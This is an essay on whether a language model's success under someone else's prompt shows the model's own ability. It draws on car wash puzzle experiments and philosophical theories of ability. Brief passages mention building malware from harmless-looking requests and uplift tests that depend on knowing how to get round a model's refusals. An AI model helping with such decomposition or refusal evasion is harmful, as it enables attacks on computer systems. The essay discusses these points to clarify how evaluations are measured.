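# Whose ability is it when a language model succeeds on a prompt someone else chose?

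## Why it matters who chooses the prompt

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. The prompt is the whole input it receives for a task, including the question and any standing instructions, examples or documents added to it. The same model can fail a task under one prompt and pass it when the prompt is worded differently, so anyone who wants to know what the model can do has to decide how much each result counts.

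Whose ability a success shows matters in practice because developers publish claims about what their models can do, and regulators increasingly require assessments of it. The question also raises a philosophical problem. Theories of ability were developed with human beings in mind, who mostly decide for themselves how to do a task, but a language model usually works from a prompt written by a user, an expert or another program, called the prompter here. A model's success may show an ability of the model, an ability the model has only with certain prompters, or an ability of the model and prompter together. "Ability" and "capability" both mean here what a system can do, as opposed to what it happens to do on one occasion.

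### The car wash question

A user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. All four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) put the same question to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, but raised the distance to 100 metres. Jo kept the question fixed and varied the text before it, running each version 20 times.

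| What stood in front of the question | Runs that recommended driving |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 20 |
| A role: expert adviser on practical decisions | 0 of 20 |
| The role, plus facts about the user and the car | 6 of 20 |
| The role, plus an instruction to set out situation, task, action and result in turn | 17 of 20 |
| The role, the instruction and the facts | 19 of 20 |
| All of these, plus background about a recent road trip | 20 of 20 |

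The instruction in the fourth row comes from a common scheme for preparing for job interviews and contains no information about cars. The facts in the third row included the make of the car and its place in the driveway, but with those facts alone the model still went wrong in 14 of 20 runs. Jo attributes the improvement to the step in which the model has to write down the task. In all 17 successful runs, the model wrote a task statement about the car, such as getting it to the car wash, while in the three failures the statement was about the person. A language model bases each new piece of text on everything before it, so once the car was in the task statement, the recommendation to drive followed easily.

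This is a small experiment on one model and one question. Seventeen successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true success rate between about 62 and 97 per cent, and Jo did not test whether the same instruction helps with other puzzles. The failure does occur in other models, though. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) reports a test of seven models on six phrasings of the question. The test compared the probabilities each model gave to "walk" and "drive" as its final word, and six of the seven favoured "walk" on every phrasing.

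Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built 1,145 questions on the same pattern, each hiding an impossible premise among numbers that make it look like a calculation problem. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8 per cent of cases, and eight of the 12 stayed below 30 per cent. The questions were chosen because a strong model had failed them, so the percentages don't show how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use.

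Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in all 20 runs with the bare question, which suggests that it cannot work out that the car has to be at the car wash. But it succeeded in 17 of 20 runs with a different prompt that added no facts, which suggests that it can. Jo also followed up wrong answers by asking how the car would get washed if its owner walked, and the model then corrected itself in 19 of the 20 runs with the bare question. This is further evidence that it can, but the follow-up question is leading, as Jo concedes, because only a person who has already seen the catch would think of asking it.

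### Choosing and acting

Many philosophical theories explain ability through an agent's options, the courses of action open to her. Roughly, she has the ability to do something if choosing one of those options would bring success. On the oldest and simplest version, the conditional analysis, a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, revised 2025) sets out two well-known objections. The first is that a good golfer who misses an easy putt tried and failed, yet she surely has the ability to sink such putts. The second comes from Keith Lehrer, who imagined a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. The man would take one if he chose to, but he cannot bring himself to choose it, so it seems wrong to call him able to take one.

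Lehrer's case fits the car wash well. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes down that the task is to get the car washed at the car wash, it will probably recommend driving. Given only the question, it never recommended driving in 20 runs. It is harder to say whether it *could not* have done so, since a model has no aversion that would explain the failure. One repair to the conditional analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Mandelkern and colleagues, requires that some "practically available" action would bring success if the agent tried it. They do not define "practically available" in simpler terms, so the repair does not yet explain why taking the sweet is unavailable to Lehrer's man.

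The philosopher Romy Jaster dropped the simple conditional. On the success view that Jaster (2020), in *Agents’ Abilities*, defends, one considers the relevant possible situations where an agent means to do something, and she has the ability if she succeeds in a large enough share of them. A darts player can hit the bull's eye if, among the relevant situations in which she means to hit it, she hits it often enough. As a formula:

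success rate = (relevant situations in which she intends it and succeeds) ÷ (relevant situations in which she intends it)

This account fits the golfer's case, since one missed putt barely changes the ratio. Jaster distinguishes the ratio from the player's track record, which covers only her actual attempts and is evidence for the ratio. Jo's counts of 0, 6 and 17 out of 20 are track records. According to Jaster, which situations are relevant and how high the success rate must be depend on the context in which someone ascribes the ability.

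Both theories assume that the agent who tries is also the agent who acts. The darts player decides to aim for the bull's eye, picks her stance and grip, and throws. If she picks badly, that counts against her ability, because picking well is part of being good at darts. The agent also has to find out what her options are. Jaster quotes the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who points out that in a realistic model of choice, the agent's own cognitive system has to work out the possible acts rather than start from a ready-made list.

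When a language model is given a prompt, the prompter usually picks the approach and the model carries it out. Jo decided that the model should state the task before recommending anything, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated it and went on from there. If we apply a theory of ability to the pair as we would to the darts player, the trying and the choice of method belong largely to the prompter, and the performance belongs to the model.

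Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, give an argument about human beings that shows why the division matters. They imagine a woman, Betty, in an unusual coma that prevents her from having any mental states but leaves intact every mechanism that would carry her from one mental state to the next. If the numbers 279 and 315 and the thought of adding them somehow entered her mind, the mechanisms would produce 594. They argue that, in a good sense, Betty still cannot add the numbers in her head, because an able agent must be able to start the action, which means supplying the mechanism with its input. They do not discuss language models, and theirs is only one of several senses of "ability". Still, a model that waits for a prompt depends on others for its input, and the same dependence is their reason for denying that Betty can add.

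Part of the approach comes from the model when it generates reasoning before its answer, and a model that writes instructions for another model is itself a prompter. In the car wash case, a model could in principle write out the goal first without being told to. How much the prompter chooses therefore varies between set-ups, so a report of the result should also describe the set-up.

### The tennis player's racquet

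Philosophers draw distinctions to explain how an agent can seem able to do something in one sense and unable in another. The best known is between general and specific abilities, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a trained tennis player. When she stands at the service line with a racquet and a ball, she has everything she needs to serve, so she has the *specific* ability. When she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she lacks the specific ability but keeps the *general* ability, since she has the training and has served many times before.

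Claude Sonnet 4.5 answering the car wash question with Jo's prompt is like a player who serves well only while a coach calls out each movement. Jo's instruction fixed the order in which the model worked, and the order made the difference. A racquet does not help a player decide how to serve, so saying that the model has the general ability to solve the question and that the prompt is merely its racquet gives the model too much credit. Some people would say that the coached player can serve and others that she cannot yet, and the distinction between general and specific ability does not settle which of them is right.

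The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin draws a different distinction, between *narrow* and *wide* abilities. An agent's narrow abilities depend only on her internal make-up, so two internally identical agents under the same laws of nature have the same narrow abilities. Wide abilities also depend on the agent's surroundings. This distinction is not the same as the one between general and specific abilities. Vetter and Jaster note that a person who gets drunk loses the narrow ability to do a handstand but keeps the general one.

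The narrow/wide distinction applies unusually cleanly to language models. A model's internal make-up consists of its architecture and its parameters, the numbers fixed by training, and these were the same in all six of Jo's conditions. So the model's narrow abilities did not change between the row with no successes and the row with 17. Either the model had the narrow ability all along and the bare question failed to bring it out, or the 17 successes show a wide ability. An experimenter can never be quite so sure that a human subject's narrow abilities stayed the same, because people tire, learn and remember between trials.

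### Two forms of claim

Part of the confusion about what models can do comes from running together two sentences:

- The model can do X.
- A user can do X using the model.

The sentences have different subjects, and neither obviously follows from the other. Even if a model cannot produce working malware by itself, inexperienced programmers might be able to produce malware with it by asking for harmless-looking pieces and fitting them together. Conversely, a model may be able to do something that most of its users cannot get it to do, because they do not know what to write. Going by his first attempt, the Mastodon user could not get sound advice about the car wash from four chatbots, but this does not establish whether the chatbots could give it.

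A claim that "a user" can do something with a model is also incomplete, because "a user" can mean any user, a typical one, or at least one. There is no settled account of when a model's having an ability implies that its users have it too, or of when a user's success with the model justifies a claim about the model.

### Three views of whose ability it is

The question of whose ability a success shows has three broad answers. None has an established name in the literature, so the labels "model view", "relative view" and "pair view" are new here.

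On the model view, the ability belongs to the model, and a good prompt only reveals it. The best reason for this view is that the prompt often contributes little. Jo's instruction mentions neither cars nor car washes, so the model must have supplied the connection between washing a car and bringing it along.

In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) offer a theory that tends to support this view. They hold that capabilities are dispositions, meaning stable, intrinsic features of a system that show in what it would do under various conditions. A wine glass, for example, is fragile even if it sits in a padded box and nobody ever strikes it. To measure a disposition, they propose holding the system fixed, varying the features of the context that are likely to matter, and recording how the probability of the behaviour changes. They write this probability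 as p(*v* | π, θ), where *v* is the behaviour, π stands for the features of the context and θ for the hidden properties of the system. A capability then concerns how success varies with the difficulty of the task. When the phrasing of a prompt changes a score, they regard the phrasing as a confound, which disturbs the measurement without reflecting the underlying capability.

Wu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, calling the failures in their test a matter of "elicitation, not competence". Elicitation means finding the conditions under which a model does a task as well as it can. When they removed the misleading framing and asked again, the models often showed the common sense that had been missing, and light changes to the prompt closed much of the gap. But their evidence is weaker than this phrase suggests. The follow-up probes concerned cases in which a model had already noticed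 the trap and complied anyway, so it is unsurprising that the model could be prompted to mention the same fact again. In many other cases, the models carried out the impossible task without raising any objection. Claude Opus 4.7 did this on 31.1 per cent of the questions and DeepSeek-R1 on 59.7 per cent.

On the relative view, the ability belongs to the model, but only relative to stated prompters, much as a train's speed belongs to the train but is relative to an observer. The main argument for this view is that success rates can differ so widely between prompters that a single figure for the model would mislead nearly everyone. If one prompter in ten uses Jo's instruction and the rest type the bare question, then at the rates Jo found for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model succeeds in 0.1 × 85 + 0.9 × 0 = 8.5 per cent of cases. If half use the instruction, the same model succeeds in 42.5 per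 cent. Jaster's account allows for this, since the relevant situations vary with the context of the person who ascribes the ability, but she writes about human agents and does not apply her account to machines.

In a follow-up experiment, even knowing the right instruction was not enough. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the first study's prompt of about ten lines, the model correctly recommended driving in all 20 runs and in all 100 further runs. Jo then placed the same four-step scheme inside the working prompt of InterviewMate, Jo's own system for coaching people in job interviews. That prompt had more than 60 lines and included style directions, such as one to lead with specifics. The model now succeeded in none of 20 runs with one user profile and in six of 20 with another. In one run it first recommended walking,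 then worked through the four steps and correctly noted that the car had to be there.

Jo blames the style directions, which led the model to commit to an answer before reasoning. That is plausible, but the long prompt differed from the short one in many other ways, and the experiment did not remove the style directions one at a time. The three conditions also did not include a bare question, so they do not show how much the short prompt added on the newer model. They do show a swing from 100 per cent to zero between two prompts that both contained the helpful scheme, one written for an experiment and the other for a working product.

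On the **pair view**, the ability belongs to the model and the prompter together, just as two people may be able to carry a piano upstairs when neither could do it alone. The first reason for this view is that nobody ever tests a model by itself. A model's parameters produce nothing until someone supplies a prompt and a method for picking each next word. The same model will get different scores in arithmetic depending on whether it is set up to answer at once, to work step by step, or to work step by step with a calculator. Each score measures the model together with its setup, so anyone who credits one of them to the model alone has chosen a setup without mentioning it.

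This argument applies to the prompt but not to the person who wrote it. Jo's ten lines are in print, so a reader who could never have devised them can copy them out. The model can then succeed with the prompt when its author is no longer involved. The pair view is more persuasive where the person keeps contributing, for example by noticing a mistake and asking the question that exposes it. Voudouris and colleagues describe such a case in "uplift" tests, in which a group of people tries to do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer system, with an AI's help. The outcome depends on the team's size, skills, motivation and knowledge of how to get round a model's refusals, perhaps more than on the AI. They write that it is then unclear whether the result reflects the AI or the human team.

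They raise this as a complaint about careless measurement, and they propose that evaluators say in advance whether they are measuring the bare model, the model with its filters and standing instructions, or the model in a continuing exchange with its users. They think no choice is right for every purpose. An intrinsic account of capabilities is thus compatible with measuring pairs, provided that the evaluator says so and does not report the pair's ability as the model's own.

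### Which prompters count

On any of these views, we still have to ask whose prompts should count when someone claims that a model can do something. These people are the reference prompters. On the relative view, an ability claim is incomplete until someone names them. On the pair view, they must be named once a claim goes beyond one particular pair, for instance to what people in general can do with the model. The model view places the ability inside the model, but its defenders still have to say which successes reveal an ability. If a prompter writes that the car must be at the car wash, they have already done the reasoning the model needed to do, so a correct answer shows very little about the model.

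In the car wash example, there are three candidates for whose prompt should count. The Mastodon user asked as most people would. Jo knew the answer and compared six set-ups, the fullest of which succeeded in all 20 runs. InterviewMate's long prompt grew over months for other purposes, and the person using the product never chose it. A company that sells a chatbot to the public has reason to consider what ordinary people can get from it, because they will be its users. An evaluator who worries about misuse has reason to consider what the most skilled person likely to get hold of the model could do with it. Both can test the same model on the same task and correctly report opposite results, because they have different prompters in mind.

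## A hundred buttons and a visitor asking the way

Two people can use the same model when only one of them knows which prompt works. An example without computers shows how that difference in knowledge affects a claim of ability. *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016) describes a woman, Lizzie, who faces a grid of a hundred buttons. One button wins her a prize, but she does not know which one, and she may press only once.

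"Lizzie is able to win the prize" does not sound true. The judgement becomes firmer when more is at stake. Suppose Lizzie is in a fast-falling plane whose console has a hundred buttons. One turns on the autopilot and the other 99 ignite the fuel. The crew ask whether anyone can turn on the autopilot, and Lizzie answers, "I can!" If they learn she has no idea which button to press, they will rightly blame her for that answer.

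Mandelkern and colleagues stop short of calling the claim about the prize false, because if Lizzie tried to win, she might happen to press the right button, and nothing in the situation determines whether she would.

### What Lizzie has available

Their theory, the act conditional analysis, repairs the simple conditional analysis by letting the thing an agent tries differ from the thing she achieves. A person can do something if and only if there is some practically available action such that, if she tried to do that action, she would do the thing in question. In symbols, without the indices for context:

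S can φ ⇔ there is an A in 𝒜 such that S does φ in f(S tries to A)

Here S is the agent, φ is the achievement, and 𝒜 is the set of actions practically available to her. The function f, from Robert Stalnaker's theory of conditionals, picks out the possible situation in which she tries to do A that is closest to the actual one.

A healthy man can breathe normally for the next five minutes, but if he tries to, he will concentrate on his breathing and spoil it. If he tries to work on a paper instead, he will breathe normally. Jo's instruction for the car wash question worked indirectly too.

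Suppose button seven wins. If "press button seven" is in the set 𝒜, Lizzie can win, because she would certainly manage to press it. So whether she can win depends entirely on what belongs in the set.

Mandelkern and colleagues offer a rule of thumb: an action is practically available to an agent if she could reasonably settle on it as a way to reach the goal or to avoid reaching it. This requires her to know that the action would have that result, though they add that a true belief might be enough. Lizzie does not know that pressing button seven wins, so pressing it is not available to her as a way of winning.

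To be available, an action must also be reasonable to choose, so knowledge alone is not enough. This is how they explain Lehrer's man who has a horror of red sweets. He knows how to take one, but for someone with his phobia it is not a reasonable choice. They concede that what a person can do may itself affect what it is reasonable for her to choose, so the account is partly circular. They aim to clarify the notion of ability, not to reduce it to something simpler.

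Availability also depends on which goal the sentence mentions. "Lizzie can press button seven" is true, because she knows that pressing button seven is a way of pressing button seven. Her finger makes the same movement whether the sentence mentions the button or the prize. One could therefore argue that Lizzie can press the first button, and the second, and so on. One of them is the winning button, so she can press the winning button, and so she can win. Mandelkern and colleagues accept this argument as valid. Listing the buttons adds them to the options under discussion, and "Lizzie can win" becomes true in the new context. Something similar can happen when an evaluator prints a list of prompts that includes the successful one. "The model can do it" then sounds obviously true, even if it sounded doubtful before.

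The sentence about Lizzie has two readings. On the *subjective* reading, the description of her situation includes only what she knows, so she cannot win because she doesn't know which button to press. On the *objective* reading, it includes all the relevant facts, including the wiring, so a bystander who has seen the wiring can truly say, "Lizzie can win; she just has to push the seventh button." Lizzie still meets a weak form of the knowledge requirement, since she knows that *if* button seven is the winning one, pressing it wins.

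### Advice for Smith and for Susie

Even on the objective reading, the fact that something could happen doesn't mean that anybody can do it. Mandelkern and colleagues show this with a game of darts. Smith is an expert who reliably hits the bull's eye from this distance. His opponent, Susie, is a small child who rarely hits the board. Neither knows that the darts are slightly heavier than usual.

"Smith is able to hit the bull's eye now; he just has to compensate for the weight" sounds true, but the same sentence about Susie doesn't, even though either of them could happen to hit it. Some particular throw would succeed if Smith tried it, and he just doesn't know which. Susie has no such throw, because whatever she tries, the dart may go anywhere.

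If an onlooker tells both players about the weight, Smith learns the one thing he was missing, but Susie can't use the information. *Ability and Possibility* draws a related distinction between a weak reading of ability claims, which accepts even an accidental success, and a strong reading, which requires more. Susie's lucky bull's eye would satisfy only the weak reading.

Lizzie needs hardly any skill, since almost anyone can press a button. If she wins after taking advice, her win is only slight evidence about her ability, whereas Smith's bull's eye after taking advice is good evidence that he can throw. Similarly, the harder a prompt is to follow, the more we learn about the model when it succeeds.

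### Who has to know

Suppose that an adviser now joins Lizzie and names the button. How much has the adviser contributed? Information theory measures the answer in bits, where one bit is what a yes-or-no question yields when both answers are equally likely. Six such questions can single out one possibility among 64, and seven can single out one among 128. For a hundred equally likely buttons the figure lies in between:

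log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits

The advice raises Lizzie's chance from 1 in 100 to 1. If the adviser says only that the winning number is ten or lower, that provides log₂ (100 ÷ 10) ≈ 3.32 bits and raises her chance to 1 in 10. An adviser who names a single button but is right only 80 per cent of the time, with mistakes spread evenly over the other buttons, provides about 4.6 bits.

These figures measure how far the advice narrows the choice, not how hard the advice was to discover or is to carry out. If a chess position offers 32 legal moves and the player has no idea which is best, naming the best one supplies five bits. An adviser who does this for 40 such moves has supplied 200 bits, and the player has only moved the pieces. In the car wash question, the entire answer, walk or drive, is a single bit. The number of bits supplied therefore has to be compared with the number the task required.

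The adviser also raises the question of whose knowledge makes an option available. There are at least three possible rules:

- **Actor rule:** the person who acts must know which option works.
- **Adviser rule:** it is enough that the person instructing her knows.
- **Someone rule:** it is enough that somebody, somewhere, knows.

They give different verdicts on whether Lizzie can win:

| Situation | Actor rule | Adviser rule | Someone rule |
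|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows which button wins | No | No | No |
| Only an engineer out of reach knows | No | No | Yes |
| Her adviser knows but has not yet spoken | No | Yes | Yes |
| Her adviser has told her which button wins | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On the objective reading, the answer is yes in every row, because the wiring is a fact whether or not anyone knows about it.

Applying the actor rule to a language model requires some observable stand-in for knowledge. A natural one is whether the model finds a working method when nobody suggests it. By this test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not solve the car wash question.

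It is less clear whether the model has the ability once the prompt is in place. The adviser can tell Lizzie "Button seven wins", or order her to press seven without mentioning a prize. Both messages narrow her choice equally and lead to the prize, but only the first gives her the knowledge that the actor rule requires. Many prompts resemble the bare order. Jo did not mention that stating the task would help, and the model could follow the instruction without representing it as a way to avoid a mistake. A strict defender of the actor rule could therefore deny that the model had the ability even in the 17 runs where it succeeded. That seems too strict, and Mandelkern and colleagues leave room for a milder view, since they think an action the agent performed will almost always count afterwards as having been available.

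On the adviser rule, whether the model has the ability depends on who is prompting it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve the question with Jo, who knew a prompt that worked, but not with someone who knew only the bare question. This is a version of the relative view in which which prompters count depends on what they know. It also matters when they know it. Jo learned which set-ups worked only by comparing the results of six, and a prompter who tries wordings until one passes a check also learns what works only from the results.

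The someone rule treats an ability as general as soon as one person has found a prompt that works. This suits an evaluator who wants to know what a model might produce if the prompt spreads, but it is of little use to a person who needs an answer tomorrow and has never heard of the prompt. Oddly, it also means that a model gains an ability on the day a stranger discovers the prompt, although none of its parameters has changed. The objective reading avoids this because a working prompt counts even before anyone finds it. But then nobody could establish that a model *cannot* do something without ruling out every possible prompt.

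The adviser rule is the most useful of the three for most test reports, because it requires the evaluator to state what the prompter knew.

### Actors that cannot try

The act conditional analysis relies heavily on trying, and this has drawn objections. In *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, Kearl and Wallace change Lehrer's case so that the woman with the phobia, Mari, does not know she has it, because her well-meaning therapist has misled her. When someone offers her red sweets, she could reasonably decide to take one, so on the subjective reading she can. But she cannot, because she is unable even to try.

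If they are right, the actor rule is too weak as well as too strict. An actor may know exactly what would work and still be unable to do it. Some language models appear to behave similarly. In tests by Wu and colleagues, models sometimes noticed the impossible premise and carried out the task anyway. We can't tell from the outputs whether those models were unable to act on what they had noticed or merely failed to.

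The objective reading gives the right verdict on Mari, since her phobia is one of the facts. Kearl and Wallace object to this reading using the philosopher Barbara Vetter's examples of things people do without trying, such as a skilled running back in American football who spots a gap and goes through it. Someone who accepts the objective reading can reply that the running back did try, without being aware of it. But Kearl and Wallace argue that if trying is that easy, the analysis assumes that agents can perform the most basic actions, which is part of what it had to explain. Roderick Chisholm made much the same objection to the simple conditional analysis in the 1960s.

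Kearl and Wallace direct this objection mainly at people who want a theory of what ability *is*. They allow that an account of what ability sentences mean may take some abilities for granted. Even so, their objection limits how useful the analysis is for language models, because anyone who applies it to a model as the actor must already have decided whether a model can try.

Mandelkern and colleagues have a proposal for things that plainly cannot. A lift does not try to carry three thousand pounds, yet "This elevator is able to carry three thousand pounds" can be true. They suggest that the sentence is about the people who operate it. Enough normal operators have an available action, namely loading the lift and pressing "up", such that if they tried it, the lift would carry the weight:

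M can φ ⇔ for enough normal operators R, there is an A in 𝒜(R) such that M does φ in f(R tries to A)

They apply this to lifts and to a rock that can tip a balance, but M could also be a language model and R its prompters. The available actions are now the operator's, so the knowledge requirement applies to the operator too. This gives the adviser rule, with reference prompters as part of the meaning of "can".

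The phrase "enough normal operators" is the weak point. Lifts work much the same way everywhere, and nearly everyone knows which button to press. Prompting has no such settled practice. Someone who types the bare car wash question is a normal user, and so is someone who habitually asks the model to state the task first. The word "normal" adds nothing if it just means whichever prompters make the sentence true.

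### A fork in the road

Logicians have made the difference between having a way to succeed and knowing it precise. Naumov and Tao (2017), in *Together We Know How to Achieve*, start with a traveller, *a*, at a fork. A sign says that one road leads to prosperity and the other to death, but not which is which. They use three symbols, with *p* standing for prosperity:

- S_a p: the traveller has a strategy that leads to prosperity.
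- K_a S_a p: she knows that she has one.
- H_a p: she knows how to reach prosperity.

At the fork, S_a p and K_a S_a p are true and H_a p is false. The traveller cannot distinguish the state in which the left road leads to prosperity from the state in which the right road does. K_a S_a p requires only that *each* state have *some* choice that leads to prosperity, whereas H_a p requires a *single* choice that leads there in *both* states, and neither "left" nor "right" does.

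Lizzie's case works the same way, with a hundred states, one for each button that might be the winner. She has a winning strategy and knows she has one, but no single button wins in all hundred states. So S corresponds roughly to the objective reading and H to the subjective one. The logic can also represent Susie, because it allows one choice to have several possible outcomes. If each of her throws may hit or miss, she has no strategy for hitting the bull's eye, and even the S formula is false.

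In these formulas, the one who knows is also the one who acts. Naumov and Tao (2018) separate these roles in *Second-Order Know-How Strategies*. They write H_C^D φ to mean that a group C knows how a group D can bring about φ. The formula is true if a single plan for D leads to φ, whatever everyone else does, in every state that C cannot tell apart from the actual one. C and D may overlap or be the same.

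Naumov and Tao's main example is a truck crossing a junction with a self-driving car close behind it. Another car is approaching from the side and will hit the truck, because its driver has missed the stop sign. The truck and the car behind it can prevent any collision if both accelerate. But buildings hide the approaching car from them, and if it were a little nearer, the truck would have to slow down instead while the car behind it kept its speed. So the two vehicles have a strategy that works, but they don't know which one it is. A third self-driving car can see everything, so it knows how the *other two* can avoid the crash. Naumov and Tao compare this to a teacher who knows how a student can succeed.

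If *m* is the model and *r* is the prompter, the actor rule requires H_m^m φ and the adviser rule requires H_r^m φ. The someone rule requires H_x^m φ for at least one person *x*. The logic also covers the knowledge of groups, which allows for a case that the three rules miss. One adviser might know only that the winning number is ten or lower, and another only that it ends in seven. Each has narrowed a hundred buttons to ten, a gain of 3.32 bits, but neither knows which button wins. Together they have all 6.64 bits needed to identify it. This is *distributed* knowledge, and a team writing a prompt may have it even when no member could write the prompt alone.

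The 2018 paper proves that if C knows how D can achieve something, then any larger group containing C knows how any larger group containing D can achieve it. So if the prompter knows how the model can succeed, the prompter and model together know how the two of them can succeed. The reverse does not follow, since the joint plan may include steps that only the prompter can carry out. A claim about the pair is therefore weaker and safer than a claim about the model alone. An evaluator who has seen only the pair succeed needs more evidence before crediting the model with the whole performance.

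This logic simplifies real prompting in two respects. It defines know-how as having a plan that succeeds in every state the knower cannot rule out, so a prompt that works in 17 of 20 runs does not qualify. The definition would need a threshold, like the success rate in Jaster's theory, to cover such cases. The 2018 definition also ignores whether the message gets through, so the third car counts as knowing how the others can avoid the crash before it has sent them anything.

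The effect of advice can depend on what the giver and receiver know about each other. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies (2025)* gives an example from a card game. A player's move can reveal something about the cards to another player who knows her strategy, but she can count on that only if she knows that the other player knows her strategy. Similarly, Lizzie has no reason to press seven on a stranger's word unless she has some reason to think the stranger knows the wiring.

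### Who earns the credit

Once Lizzie's adviser tells her that button seven wins, she can win on all three rules, but it would still be odd to congratulate her on finding the button. Philosophers have long argued over a similar oddity in knowledge people get from others.

John Greco's *Knowledge as Credit for True Belief* (2003) proposes that when we say someone knows something, we give her credit for getting it right through her own ability. Knowledge is supposed to differ from a lucky guess in the same way that a basketball star's long-distance shot, which earns her credit, differs from a beginner's lucky one. A review of Greco's later book *Achieving Knowledge* describes such an ability as a fairly stable disposition to form mostly true beliefs in a given environment.

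In *Knowledge and credit*, Lackey (2008) defends a counterexample. Morris has just arrived at the station in Chicago and wants to find the Sears Tower. He asks the first adult he sees, who happens to have lived in the city all her life, and she tells him that the tower is two blocks east. Morris believes her. According to Lackey, Morris now knows where the tower is, but the passer-by deserves the credit for his being right.

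Greco replied that Morris knows only if he can reliably tell good sources from bad, and that his success is then partly due to this ability. Lackey agrees that Morris has the ability if it means only that he would not ask a toddler or believe someone who put the tower in France, but she says this does not explain why he is right about the exact location. If it means that he can tell a competent local from a plausible liar, he lacks it, and so does nearly everyone who believes a stranger on a plane about her name or job. Greco would then have to deny that such people know what they have been told.

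Riggs (2008), in *Two problems of easy credit*, distinguishes credit as praise from credit as merely attributing a success to someone. Morris may deserve no praise for his belief even if its truth is attributable to him. For a language model, attribution is the relevant sense, since the question is what the success shows about the model, not whether the model deserves praise.

Greco and Riggs also object that credit can be shared. In Greco's words, it "is not swamped by the able performance of others". Ernest Sosa compares the hearer to a quarterback, who earns part of the credit for a touchdown pass even though a teammate has to catch it. Although Lackey agrees that people often share credit, she thinks Morris is more like a quarterback who knows not to throw to the spectators but has no idea whether the player who catches the ball is well placed.

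Lackey's main objection is that no single standard of credit gives the right results. She compares Morris with Fiona, who sees a barn from her car and correctly believes that it is a barn, not knowing that it is the only real one in an area full of fake barn fronts. Many philosophers deny that Fiona knows it is a barn, because she was lucky to look at the real one. Yet her eyesight contributed far more to her true belief than Morris's judgement did to his, so any standard low enough to give Morris credit also gives it to Fiona. Sosa accepts that Fiona has knowledge of a basic kind. Lackey answers with further cases in which someone deserves partial credit but is right partly by luck.

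This is a serious problem for anyone who wants credit to mark the boundary between knowledge and luck, but less serious for dividing a success between a model and its prompter, which doesn't require a boundary. One of Lackey's examples shows how the division might go. A birdwatcher recognises a bird as a hawk, and an expert tells her that it is a Harris's hawk. Suppose the region has 64 equally common species of bird of prey, 16 of them hawks. The birdwatcher then supplies log₂ (64 ÷ 16) = 2 bits and the expert supplies the remaining 4.

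Credit for a model's success can rarely be divided so neatly, but we can still ask what would have happened if one party had been different. Lackey does this with Morris. If Morris had asked a passer-by who always confuses the Sears Tower with another building, he would have been wrong, even though he would have acted in the same way. Jo's experiment has the same form, but the prompt changes instead of the passer-by.

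On that evidence alone, the credit would seem to go to the prompter, but we can also keep the advice the same and change who receives it. Smith hits the bull's eye when he is told about the heavy darts, while Susie probably misses with the same advice. Success will tend to look like the prompter's doing when an experiment varies only the prompts, and like the model's when it varies only the models.

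## An addition prompt that contains the answer

A prompter can contribute so much that a correct answer shows nothing about the model's skill. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a user who tells a language model to output 57 whatever he asks, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model correctly replies "57", but nobody would take this as evidence that it can add. In a variant, the user asks for a random number between 50 and 60, and the model happens to pick 57.

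Harding and Sharadin argue that the usual way of thinking about a model's abilities cannot explain what is wrong here. They call it the orthodox analysis and suspect that most practitioners hold it:

M is able to φ ⇔ there are background conditions B in which M reliably succeeds at φ

M is the model, which they identify by its architecture and parameters alone. The background conditions are everything an evaluator sets around it, including the prompt template, the sampling method and any tools. The analysis is attractive because a failure under poor conditions should not count against an ability. An expert on Ming vases can still recognise forgeries even if she misses one in bad light. For a model, a low reasoning setting can be a poor condition. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 got 76.6 per cent of additions right on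 its minimal reasoning setting and 98.4 per cent on its maximal one.

The word "reliably" excludes the prompt exactly as the user wrote it, since only 38 of the 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers add up to 57. But Harding and Sharadin let a prompting strategy be any rule that turns a question into an input, and that permits this one:

(x, y) → "Whatever I ask, output [the value of x + y]. What is x + y?"

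The prompter works out each sum and writes it in place of the brackets. A model that can only copy a number then gets all 8,100 sums right, so on the orthodox analysis it is able to add, even though the prompter has done all the adding. Harding and Sharadin call such conditions gerrymandered. The objection from rigged conditions applies to any account on which success in a single set-up is enough for having an ability.

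### Trying without an agent

Their remedy, the conditional analysis of model abilities, adds an if-clause:

M is able to φ ⇔ there are background conditions B in which this reliably holds: if being directed at φ best explains M's output, then M succeeds at φ

For short, they say that the model "tries" to φ when the if-clause is true. They don't mean that it wants anything or makes an effort. They assume that present models are not agents, although the analysis would still apply if that turned out to be wrong. Saying that an output is directed at adding is a way of explaining it by a goal, and they judge the explanation by its predictions about what the model would have done with a different input. This gives a test with two parts. An output counts as an attempt at φ if:

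- it changes when someone alters the input in a way that matters to φ, and
- it stays the same when someone alters the input in a way that does not.

A model can try to add two numbers and fail. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models, most of them from 2025, "What is A + B?", with 100 questions at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew, except in a model that could run code. Of the errors, 87.9 per cent of those by Claude Opus 4.1 and 92.4 per cent of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro fitted one of two patterns, in which the model either carried wrongly next to a column that added up to 9 or 10 or misaligned the digits of the two numbers. A model producing arbitrary numbers would rarely make these mistakes, so they count as failed attempts at addition and are evidence against the ability at those lengths.

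The full procedure for evaluating a model has five steps:

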